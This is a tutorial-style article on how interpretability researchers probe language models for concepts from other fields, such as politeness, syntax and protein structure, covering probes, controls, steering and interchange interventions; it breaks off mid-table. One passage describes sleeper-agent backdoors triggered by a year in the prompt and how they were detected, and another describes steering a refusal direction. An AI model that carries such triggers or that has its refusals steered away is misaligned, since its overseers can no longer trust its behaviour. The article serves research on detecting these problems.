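# Concepts from linguistics, psychology and other fields sought inside language models

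## What it means to look for another field's concept inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how such a network turns its input into a prediction. Some interpretability researchers take a concept that another discipline has already defined, such as syntactic structure in linguistics, false belief in psychology or common descent in biology, and test whether the network's internal numbers represent it. Researchers also run such tests on networks that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, where the concepts come mostly from biology.

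### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A look-up table then turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The table typically has 50,000 or 150,000 entries, according to Bau (2026), in *Neural Mechanics Week 1*, the slides of an introductory lecture by David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens and brings it to the current one. A small two-layer network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds something to it:

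h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector for one token after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds at that layer and m(l) is what the MLP adds. Researchers call the running total h(l) the residual stream. A token's activation at layer l is h(l), though some studies use a(l), m(l) or a single number in h(l) instead. After the last layer, a decoder turns the final vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

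In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at the last token of a sentence can therefore contain information from the whole sentence, unlike the activation at the first token, so a study has to state which token and layer its activations came from.

Because every layer adds to the same vector, a researcher can also apply the decoder at a middle layer and see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens. Bau runs it on Llama 3.1-8B with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Layer 30 decodes to "horn" and layer 31, the last, to "trumpet". In a second example, from 2024 work by Wendler, the prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur", and the layers shortly before the end decode to the English word "flower", although the prompt contains no English. Bau offers his students the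 hypothesis that a language-independent concept sits between the two languages, and asks them how they would test it. The hypothesis needs testing because the logit lens can only output vocabulary entries, and it outputs one whatever the vector contains. The method is also of limited help with a property like politeness, which applies to a whole sentence and may not appear as a candidate for the next word.

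### Three claims about a polite and a blunt request

"Could you possibly send me the file when you have a moment?" is a more polite request than "Send me the file now." Someone who reports that a model "has" the concept of politeness could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is about behaviour, such as that the model picks the first request as more polite or writes a warmer reply to it. The evidence is limited to inputs and outputs, and a rule that looked for "could" and "possibly" would do just as well on this pair.

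A second claim is that the activations carry information about politeness. To test it, a researcher gathers many requests that people have rated for politeness, runs them through the model, saves the activations and trains a probe, a small model that predicts the rating from the activation. Neural Mechanics' *Probing* (2026), a set of slides from Bau's course, describes the procedure as defining the concept with labelled data, training the probe on half of the data and measuring its accuracy on the other half. If the probe correctly sorts requests that were not in its training data, something in the activations correlates with politeness. This doesn't show that the language model itself worked out how polite each request was. The activations are bound to contain traces of input words such as "possibly", and a flexible probe may work out the answer itself. Researchers use baselines and control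 tasks to detect these two problems.

The strongest of the three claims is that the model uses the information. To test it, the researcher has to change something inside the model. One method, steering, adds a vector that stands for "more polite" to the activations while the model runs. Another, the interchange intervention, replaces the activation from the polite request with the one from the blunt request. If the model then replies as though the request had been blunt, the activation at that place affected the reply. In a February 2026 lecture (Bau Lab, 2026), Bau described causal tracing, another method of this kind, as a way to learn which information the network uses to determine its output, as well as which information is present.

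Bau Lab's *Week 0*, the opening notes of the same course, explains the logic with an older experiment on a network that generates pictures of bedrooms. Bau and colleagues generated one picture with a lit lamp and marked the pixels that the lamp illuminated. They then regenerated the picture about 9,000 times, each time with a different neuron set to zero, and ranked the neurons by their effect on the marked pixels. The top-ranked neuron also switched lights on and off in many other pictures. The notes' example for text is a 2024 experiment by Todd and colleagues. They gave a language model a few pairs of opposites, extracted a vector from the outputs of its attention heads and inserted that vector while the model processed "The word 'fast' means". The model continued with "slow", though the new prompt contained no pairs of opposites. Both results are persuasive because the component the researchers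 found in one setting had the same effect in others.

In practice, one of the three claims can hold while another fails. A model trained to be courteous to everyone might send the same reply to both requests, even though a probe could tell the requests apart perfectly. Bau Lab's notes give a real example from a 2025 study by Rager and colleagues, in which DeepSeek models encode politically sensitive topics internally but refuse to discuss them. If a model is asked to count the words in each request, politeness may be readable from its activations but have no effect on the count. A claim about use therefore applies to a particular output, and showing use in one task does not show it in another. Buehler, who tested Google's small open model gemma-4-E4B-it on materials science, starts from the point that a correct answer does not show whether a model represents or uses the physics behind it.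 Buehler reports that experiments can separate whether a concept is readable from whether it causally controls the answers.

Researchers' labels do not always show which claim they are making. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's vocabulary, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest technical meaning requires a causal explanation in terms of the model's intermediate representations, which rules out behavioural tests and purely correlational readings of activations. A looser meaning includes any inspection of a model's internals. A paper that calls itself mechanistic may therefore meet only the looser definition.

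Causal experiments also have a weakness, because an intervention can push a network into a state it never reaches on ordinary input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, cites a warning that swapping activations may switch on dormant pathways instead of revealing the ones the model normally uses.

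### What makes a concept a domain concept

A domain concept is one that a discipline outside machine learning defines and studies. Politeness qualifies because linguists have theories of what it is, have collected requests and had speakers rate them, and know what people mistake for it. People can confuse it with formality, though a legal demand can be formal and hostile, or with the presence of "please", though "Will you please stop" is hardly deferential. A machine-learning researcher working alone could write a definition and label some sentences, but would find it harder to list these confusions. The list matters most for the second and third claims because it identifies the rival explanations an experiment has to exclude. A probe that detects formality will score well on any collection of requests in which the formal ones happen to be the polite ones, and steering along the same direction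 will also change the replies. Both results would be sound, but they would be about formality rather than politeness.

The survey of language abilities makes the same point about grammar, that locating a circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) does not confirm that the circuit implements a general rule of the language. Social scientists treat this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure.

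By contrast, the induction head, one of the best-studied objects in interpretability, comes from the study of networks. It is an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, so a model can continue "ABABA" with "B". Researchers defined it by what networks do, so no outside body of knowledge could show that their definition was wrong.

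Linguistics, for example, contributes the minimal pair, two sentences constructed to differ in one respect and match in everything else. Brennan (2025), in *Two papers on probing LLMs for linguistic interpretability*, describes studies led by Linyang He that combine minimal pairs with a linear probe. The polite and blunt requests above are a poor minimal pair because they also differ in length, vocabulary, sentence type and urgency, and a probe could use any of these instead of politeness to tell them apart.

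### How the search spread from grammar

Researchers looked for grammar first. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks back to 2016, when most of the networks were recurrent ones that read a sentence word by word. BlackBoxNLP, a workshop for this research, first met in 2018, and ACL, the main conference of computational linguistics, opened a track for interpretability in 2020. Researchers also had doubts early on, because without proper experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from those of a trained network. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in research on image networks. The group around him turned to language in 2021. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it did not engage the researchers already working on language, so old debates about correlation and causation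 started over.

The range of concepts widened after that. A study from MATS, a research fellowship programme, probed for more than 100 features in ten categories, across seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Work drawing on psychology examined how models track the beliefs of characters in a story. In biology, a study on the website of Mila, a research institute in Quebec, traced 22 concepts from annotations of human proteins through eight protein models. It found basic chemical properties in the early layers, local folding patterns after them and larger functional units in the middle. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2026) compared what a music generator had learned with the categories of music theory. Some of the newer findings have already been overturned. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation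 Real?* (2026) re-examined parallels between language models and brains in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Of three parallels in its wider audit, only a linear map of the world held up in every model. An apparent code for numerical magnitude was an effect of selection bias, and a supposed separation of language from other functions did not hold up under stricter controls.

### The Neural Mechanics course

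In spring 2026 Bau's laboratory tried to produce research on domain concepts systematically, through a course. The course page (Northeastern University, 2026) describes teams of a doctoral student from another discipline, one or more graduate students in computer science or machine learning, and a mentor from the laboratory. Each team was to pick a concept from the doctoral student's discipline and write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, the large machine-learning conferences. The opening notes suggest starting points.

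| Field | Suggested concepts |
|---|---|
| Biology | Evolutionary relationships, protein structure, ecological relationships |
| Linguistics | Politeness strategies, evidentiality (how a speaker marks the source of a statement), discourse structure |
| Psychology | Theory of mind, temporal reasoning, causal attribution |
| Physics and chemistry | Conservation laws, reaction mechanisms, spatial reasoning |
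| Law | Precedent, burden of proof, jurisdiction |
| Music | Harmonic relationships, rhythmic patterns, musical form |

Some concepts are closer to ready for an experiment than others. A lawyer can label passages by which party bears the burden of proof. "Temporal reasoning" and "spatial reasoning" are broad abilities, and a team would have to narrow either one considerably before anyone could label an example.

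The timetable covered all three claims, though not in order of strength. Teams pitched their concepts in the second week of January and were introduced to steering a week later. They then built datasets to measure behaviour, looked at the geometry of activations, ran causal experiments and, in mid-February, trained probes. In March they moved on to circuits and compared several models. Bau Lab's *Prologue* explains that the methods useful for exploration came early so that students could begin research while still learning.

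Bau Lab's *Finding a Good Research Question*, an essay for the same students, advises a team to check first that a leading commercial model reliably shows the behaviour they want to study. They should then find the smallest open model that also shows it, because a model with one billion parameters is far easier to study than one with 70 billion. Next, they should look for "signs of life", meaning visible structure in the activations. If they find nothing in the first few hours, the tools are wrong, the hypothesis is wrong, or current methods cannot interpret the phenomenon. The essay also advises against studying sentiment, subject-verb agreement and numbers in small models, which others have already studied many times.

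This is reasonable advice for a student with one semester. But teams that follow it will tend to drop concepts that leave no obvious trace before testing them properly, which makes it harder to find out later how often models represent experts' concepts. The grading rules partly counter this, since the notes define success as rigorous investigation and describe carefully validated negative results as publishable.

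Bau's long-term aim is an "atlas of neural concepts", a map of the internal structures that drive what models do. The notes propose that a concept inside a network is an invariant, something whose role stays the same when the language, phrasing or context changes. This is a stricter test than finding the concept with one probe on one dataset, and it seems right for conservation laws. It fits politeness less well, because what counts as polite differs between languages and settings. A structure that stayed the same in every context might represent something more general than what linguists mean by politeness.

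Final presentations were scheduled for 21 April 2026, with papers due the next day. The course site lists no finished papers, and no paper naming the course as its origin had been found by early October. This is only weak evidence that the course led to no papers, since manuscripts from April could still be in review and a published paper need not mention the class in which it began. For now, the course is evidence of how one laboratory thinks such research should be organised, but it has produced no known results about the concepts on its list.

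## How a concept is read out of a model and how the reading is tested

In most studies, whatever the concept, researchers choose examples, fit a probe to the activations, check whether something other than the concept could explain the probe's success, and intervene on the model. Published disputes are mostly about the checks and the interventions, but badly chosen examples can make both pointless.

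### Choosing the examples, the token and the layer

A researcher probing for politeness might start with 2,000 requests that speakers have rated, half as polite and half as blunt. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, the probing notes from the Neural Mechanics course, recommends equal classes like these and a split into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The researcher fits the probe on the training set, uses the validation set to choose between versions of it, and scores the chosen version once on the test set. *Tutorial* also warns about confounds, which are properties that happen to accompany the concept. If most training sentences that mention France also mention Paris, a probe for France may detect Paris instead. The remedy is to balance the training data and test on sentences that mention France but not Paris.

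Using paired examples balances much of the content between the two classes in advance. "Could you send me the file?" and "Send me the file" share a verb, an object and a situation, so a probe can't use any of those to tell the classes apart. But if one member of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe has already been trained on most of the test sentence. Both members of a pair therefore have to go in the same set, as do all the requests by one writer.

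The last token is a natural place to take the activation because it comes after the whole request. But of these two sentences, only the polite one ends in a question mark, so a probe there could score well by detecting punctuation alone. The researcher could instead add the same closing words to every request and take the activation from those, or average over all the tokens. An average shows only that the information is somewhere in the request, so the probe has to work on a single token to show that the model has gathered the information in one place.

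To choose a layer, researchers usually fit a separate probe at each one and compare the accuracies. A model with 32 layers and three candidate tokens gives 96 probes, and the best of them will look good partly by luck, so researchers should choose the probe on a validation set and measure its accuracy on a different set. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to report the trend across layers as well as the peak, and to repeat the analysis with other random seeds and data splits.

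### Linear probes and differences of means

The standard probe is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, then adds the results and b to get a total, z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a probability between 0 and 1. With h = (1.5, 1), w = (2, −1) and b = 0, z is 2 and the probability that the request is polite is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

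A linear probe can find a concept only if activations vary along a straight line as the concept varies. An MLP probe puts a small hidden layer between the activation and the answer, so it can find curved patterns too. That flexibility also makes it more likely that the probe, rather than the model, computes the concept.

A second method needs no training at all:

v = mean(h | polite) − mean(h | blunt)

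This difference of means, v, is the vector from the average blunt activation to the average polite one. The researcher scores a new request by computing h·v. With paired data, v equals the average difference within a pair, so anything both members share cancels out, but any consistent difference between them remains, including differences in length or the use of question marks. The trained vector w usually points in a somewhat different direction from v. Training can give a low weight to a coordinate that differs between the classes on average but also varies a lot within each class, while v includes the full average difference in that coordinate.

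Directions of this kind can work well even when the examples used to build them have little to do with the target. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team built a direction from the difference of means between "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. None of these examples contained the trigger, yet the direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. MacDiarmid's team suggested that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. This is not a problem if the direction is used only as an alarm, but it is a serious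 problem for a claim about what the direction represents, because a direction built from some other contrast might have scored as well.

### Distance probes

Some domain concepts are relations between items. In the family tree of a group of languages, or the syntax tree of a sentence, the fact to recover is how many steps separate two items. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a probe for syntax trees that learns a matrix B, chosen so that

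squared distance = ||B(h_i − h_j)||²

comes as close as possible to the number of steps between items i and j.

Suppose two words have the activations h1 = (1, 0, 5) and h2 = (0, 1, −5). Their difference is (1, −1, 10), so the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 + 100 = 102, nearly all of it from the third coordinate. Let B keep the first two coordinates and drop the third. The difference becomes (1, −1) and the squared distance falls to 2, which matches two steps in a tree. A third word at (0, 0, 2) is mapped by B to (0, 0), at a squared distance of 1 from each of the others. The three distances fit a tree in which the third word is the parent of the other two. The probe uses squared distances because the squared lengths of steps at right angles add up, by Pythagoras' theorem, so two such steps of length 1 end at a squared distance of 2 from where they began.

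The tree became visible in the distances only after B removed an unrelated coordinate. The same freedom in choosing B can produce a misleading fit when there are few items. Activations in a mid-sized model have around 4,000 numbers. If a study has 30 languages with one activation each, an unrestricted B can almost always reproduce the step counts of any tree over those languages, even one with shuffled labels. A close fit to the languages used to fit B is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the real tree. The researcher has to leave whole languages or branches out of the fitting and predict their distances, then repeat the test with shuffled trees to see how well a meaningless tree does.

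### Control tasks and selectivity

The shuffled tree is one form of an idea that Hewitt and Liang introduced for word labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Probes had by then reached high accuracy on many linguistic tasks, and Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of it came from the activations and how much from the probe's own capacity to learn.

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. To build the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used it for all occurrences of that word. "Walk" might become an adjective, and "the" a plural noun. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still builds its control this way. The random tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word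 and memorising its tag. Since most words in the test text also occur in the training text, memorising raises accuracy on the test text too. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang ran this test on ELMo, a 2018 language model made of recurrent networks, using a standard collection of hand-parsed English sentences. The table gives accuracy on the real task in percent and selectivity in percentage points. The MLP probe has one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

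| Source of activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP probe: accuracy | MLP probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

On the first layer, the MLP probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but 21.5 points less selective. It had reached 92.8% on the random tags, so its 97.3% on the real ones was weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units barely changed its accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. The two probes also made different errors. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang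 suspected that the probe itself had combined the final -s with signs of a proper noun, which the linear probe was less able to do.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. On accuracy alone, the first layer seems slightly better at parts of speech than the second. Hewitt and Liang suggested instead that probes score higher on the first layer because they can read each word's identity from it more easily.

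Their method drew objections within a year. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs controls but thought this one too unlike language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same random tag. The ideal solution to the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for new words, which would not be ideal for real tagging. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the help of the activations. This measure reflects the effort of extracting a concept as well as the final accuracy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the proposed method scored 74.48% on the random tags, about 20 points below its score on the real ones.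 This made it the worst probe in the study by selectivity, although a separate test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random tags is due to the probe alone, since activations contain the identity of the word and the random tags depend only on that.

These objections limit how much the absolute value of a selectivity score means, but a score close to zero is still a warning. Researchers have to adapt the control to their concept. If every polite request in a dataset is a different sentence, a probe trained on a random label for each sentence learns nothing it can apply to new sentences. The random labels have to follow something that recurs, such as the main verb.

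*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states, saved while a model reasons step by step, will produce a correct answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. To test for this, one control gives every state at a given position the same random label. A second shuffles the true labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate for that position but breaks the link between individual states and their labels. Position alone cannot account for the probes' performance, because all 50 probes at the layers in the main text beat the second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

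The word "selectivity" also has a second use. The "selectivity test" in Bau Lab's tutorial scores a past-tense probe against labels for negation, where it should do no better than chance. This tests whether the probe responds to a second concept and does not measure memorising.

### Surface baselines

A probe can pass the control task without detecting the concept. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that high probe scores often come from superficial cues in the context. To measure this, researchers train a separate predictor on simple properties of the input, without the language model's activations. These properties may be word counts or sentence length for text, and the frequencies of single letters or short strings of letters for DNA. Bau Lab's *Week 10* gives the course's checklist for validating a result, which includes word frequency and position among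 the simple explanations to rule out.

An invented example shows why both comparisons are necessary. A linear probe for politeness reaches 86% accuracy on held-out requests. On a control task, which gives each main verb a random label, the same kind of probe reaches 61%. A predictor given only word counts reaches 82% on the real labels.

| Comparison (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
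| Selectivity | 86 − 61 | 25 points |
| Gain over word counts | 86 − 82 | 4 points |

The probe's selectivity of 25 points means that it does much better on politeness than on arbitrary labels, so memorising verbs does not explain its score. But "possibly", "please" and "would" go with politeness in both the training and test sets, and a predictor with no access to the language model does nearly as well by counting them, leaving only 4 points for anything beyond these surface cues. If the test set has 200 requests, 4 points is eight requests, and the standard error of the 86% score alone is about 2.5 points.

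The model may represent more about politeness than the 4 points reflect. Its activations may contain both the word cues and a fuller measure of politeness, but the two agree so often on ordinary requests that the fuller measure can add little to the score. A better test set would include requests for which the cues give the wrong answer, such as "Will you please stop" or a considerate request with no polite formula in it, mixed so that word counts score 50%. If a probe still reached 80% there, that would be good evidence of something beyond word counts. A probe that fell to 52% would have been relying on word cues, though a probe with better training data might still be able to read politeness from the activations.

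### Randomly initialised models

Another comparison keeps the network's architecture but replaces its learned weights with random numbers. This network has learned nothing, so a method that finds a concept in it is detecting something other than what training produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and obtained apparently significant brain responses. These appeared because the statistical analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

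The paper applies the same idea to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The experiment averaged activations over the tokens in each of 1,000 film-review sentences, then trained linear probes on these averages to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers trended in the expected direction. This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence acts as a scrambled word count, and word counts are a good guide to whether a film review is positive.

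The test itself is simple. If B is now the number of random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random copies does as well as the trained model, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty such copies are enough to get p below 0.05.

The result depends on what the researcher randomises. In Hewitt and Liang's table, the untrained network kept ELMo's trained word vectors and had random weights only in the part that combines words in context. A linear probe reached 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The comparison isolates what training added through context. Randomising the whole network would also remove the trained word vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options, including partly trained models and random rotations of the activations. Rotations suit claims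 about single neurons but not linear probes, because rotating w in the same way gives the same predictions.

A layer that fails this test may still contain the information. In the paper's test on part-of-speech tags, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, much of which is already available in the vectors for individual words. The result shows only that training had not made the tags detectably easier to read at those layers.

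### New kinds of example

A probe that relies on a quirk of its training dataset will still score well on held-out examples from that dataset, because they share the quirk. A harder test is to train the probe on one dataset and score it on another that was built differently. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained grammar probes on BLiMP, a standard collection of minimal pairs, and scored them on the paper's own synthetic sentences. Across six models of one to nine billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.97 or 0.98.

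Testing a probe on a second dataset proves more when that dataset differs more from the training data. If a politeness probe is trained on requests to Wikipedia editors and tested on requests from another online forum, the topic changes but the medium stays the same. Tests on spoken requests, another language or polite refusals would be harder. For concepts in biology, a comparable test holds out whole families of organisms from training, because closely related species are nearly duplicate examples.

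### Steering and removal

All the tests so far concern what someone can read from the activations, not whether the model uses it. Steering tests use by adding a direction to the activation:

h' = h + αv

The vector v can be a difference of means or the weights of a linear probe, and α sets the strength. With h = (1, 2), v = (0.5, −1) and α = 2, the new activation h' = h + αv is (2, 0). The model then continues its computation from h'. A small α may have no effect and a very large one tends to produce garbled text, so researchers try a range of strengths. They should also try random vectors of the same length, to check that the effect depends on the direction of v and not just its size.

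One of the best-known examples is a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues use to explain the method. Arditi and colleagues took the mean activation over prompts that a model refuses and subtracted the mean over matched prompts that it answers. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space, and intervening along it strongly changes how often the model refuses.

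If steering along a politeness direction makes a model's replies more courteous, this proves that a change in that direction, at that layer and strength, affects courtesy. The model still may not use the direction when it isn't being steered, and the direction may represent formality instead of politeness. Since every later layer adds to the same running total, part of the added vector v may also reach the decoder and simply make "please" more likely. Barez and colleagues add that a direction found with one model, task or set of inputs may not work on another, and that an intervention can affect several features at once. They treat steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

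The opposite experiment removes a direction:

h' = h − ((h·w) / ||w||²) w

If w = (1, 0), removing this direction changes the activation (3, 4) to (0, 4), and the probe can no longer read anything from it. Researchers call this amnesic probing. If the model then performs worse, this suggests that it was using the information, provided that the removal did not damage something else. If performance stays the same, the model may not need the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that networks often have several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so when a researcher removes one, others compensate.

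Another method, which takes less computation, calculates what a very small change would do without making it. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, takes a concept direction and counts the share of examples in which a small step along it would raise the probability of a given answer. Bau Lab's tutorial presents a high score as stronger causal evidence than probe accuracy, but it also tells students to confirm the result by steering. This check is essential because a change large enough to matter may not have the effect calculated for a tiny step.

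### Interchange interventions

Unlike steering, an interchange intervention starts from a hypothesis about how the model reaches its answer, written as a small algorithm with named variables. For example, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesis is that the model computes one intermediate variable, whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then outputs the other name.

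To test the hypothesis, the researcher runs a second sentence in which Tom and Ann find something and Tom is the giver. The variable has the value "second" in the Juana sentence and "first" in the Tom sentence. The researcher takes the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable from the Tom run, puts it into the Juana run and lets the model finish the sentence. If the hypothesis is right, the model should treat the first person named as the giver and output "Kristi". "Juana" would mean that the swap had no effect on the answer. "Ann" would mean that the swap had carried over the Tom sentence's answer and not just the variable. Steering rarely allows such exact predictions.

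Interchange intervention accuracy is the score for many such swaps:

accuracy = swaps in which the output matches the hypothesis / all swaps

If 150 of 200 swaps produce the predicted name, the accuracy is 75%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), a study of how models follow what characters believe, define the score this way. To interpret it, readers also need to know how often the swap should change the answer. If the variable has the same value in both sentences of half the pairs, a swap that does nothing will score 50% in a model that solves the task.

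The 75% is also ambiguous because the hypothesis may be right for three-quarters of sentence types and wrong for the rest, or roughly right for all of them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) criticises the single score for revealing little about where a hypothesis holds, and proposes sorting inputs into groups in which the swaps behave as predicted.

### How much an interchange score proves

Models seldom represent a variable with a single dedicated neuron. Researchers therefore apply a map to the activations from two inputs, swap some of the resulting coordinates and map the result back. They train the map so that the swaps have the effects the hypothesis predicts, then score it on new pairs of inputs. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation. Sutter and colleagues studied more flexible maps.

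They proved that, under fairly weak conditions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, there is a map that aligns the two. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every output is reachable from each layer. The proof does not guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data or that it would work on new inputs, so the researchers also ran experiments. With flexible non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on the name task in randomly weighted models from Pythia, a family of open language models. They also aligned the algorithm with trained Pythia models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, the most flexible map gave near-perfect scores at every stage of training. Linear maps came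 close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

A perfect interchange score can therefore come from the map rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang found a similar problem in 2019, when they showed that an MLP probe's high accuracy could come from the probe itself. Using only linear maps largely solves the problem in these experiments, but it assumes that models encode concepts linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are encoded in other ways. They call this a dilemma and do not claim to have solved it. A practical approach for studying a domain concept is to use a linear map, run the same search on a randomly initialised model and report both scores.

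Interventions, even simple ones, can also put a network into unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three common methods: patching along a difference of means, reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and interchange through a learned linear map. All three moved activations further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. This happened even with methods that had produced the expected behaviour with high accuracy. Swapping an entire activation reduces the problem, since the model produced that vector on a real input, but it changes everything else in the vector along with the concept.

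Researchers still disagree about how much causal tests can establish. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees that interventions are useful but points out that when one hypothesis gets a high interchange score, an incompatible one may score just as high. Studies usually report this score as a single number, and the paper recommends that they also report its uncertainty and name the alternatives they have not excluded. This seems the stronger position, particularly for domain concepts, because the literature in their disciplines already lists many of the alternatives.

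Bau Lab's tutorial gives a reading for each combination of probe and intervention results. The last column sets a competing explanation beside each.

| Probe | Intervention | Tutorial's reading | Competing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Changes the output | The information is present and the model uses it | The direction represents a related concept, such as formality |
| Succeeds | Has no effect | The information is present but unused in this task | Another pathway compensates |
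| Fails | Changes the output | The model uses the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read | The intervention put the network in an unnatural state |
| Fails | Has no effect | The information is absent | The researcher chose the wrong layer or token, or had too few examples |

The competing explanations are easier to exclude if the researcher writes down a prediction before intervening, as Bau Lab's checklist for week 10 recommends. The prediction should also cover what will stay the same. If an activation represents the politeness of a request, swapping it should change how warmly the model replies, but not which file it offers to send, the length of the reply, or the use of contractions. If the use of contractions also changes, the swap has probably changed formality.

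## Grammar

Linguists had already prepared much of the data when researchers began to look for grammar inside networks. A treebank is a collection of sentences in which annotators have marked each word's part of speech and its grammatical links to other words. Researchers can use these annotations directly as labels for a probe.

### How a parsed sentence becomes labels

Parts of speech are the simplest case, with one label per word. Rocchetti and Ferrara's *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models* uses the sentence "And then, the cucumber was hurled into the air", where the label for "cucumber" is singular noun. Agreement is the rule that a verb matches its subject in number. Its label can describe the whole sentence, which is correct with "was" and wrong with "were". The most informative sentences have another noun between the subject and the verb,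 as in "The cat that chased the dogs is sleeping", where a model that relied on the nearest noun would predict "are".

A dependency tree represents a sentence's structure by linking every word except the root to one other word, called its head. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's explanation of his method, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Chef" links directly to "was", but "store" is four links from "was", through "to", "went" and "chef".

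| Pair of words | Positions apart in the sentence | Links apart in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| chef, was | 6 | 1 |
| store, was | 1 | 4 |
| chef, store | 5 | 3 |

The sentence has 11 words, which make 55 pairs, and the distances between the words in each pair are the labels for a distance probe. The pairs at distance 1 are enough to redraw the tree, but they don't show which word in each pair is the head. A second probe predicts each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. In each linked pair, the word with the smaller depth is the head.

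### The 2019 syntax probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the activations of ELMo and two sizes of BERT contain whole syntax trees. They tested their probes on *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English. After fitting a distance probe to each layer, they joined the words of every test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance. They counted the links that matched the annotators' tree, ignoring direction and punctuation. The last column of the table comes from the depth probe.

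| Source of the prediction | Correct links (%) | Correct root (%) |
|---|---|---|
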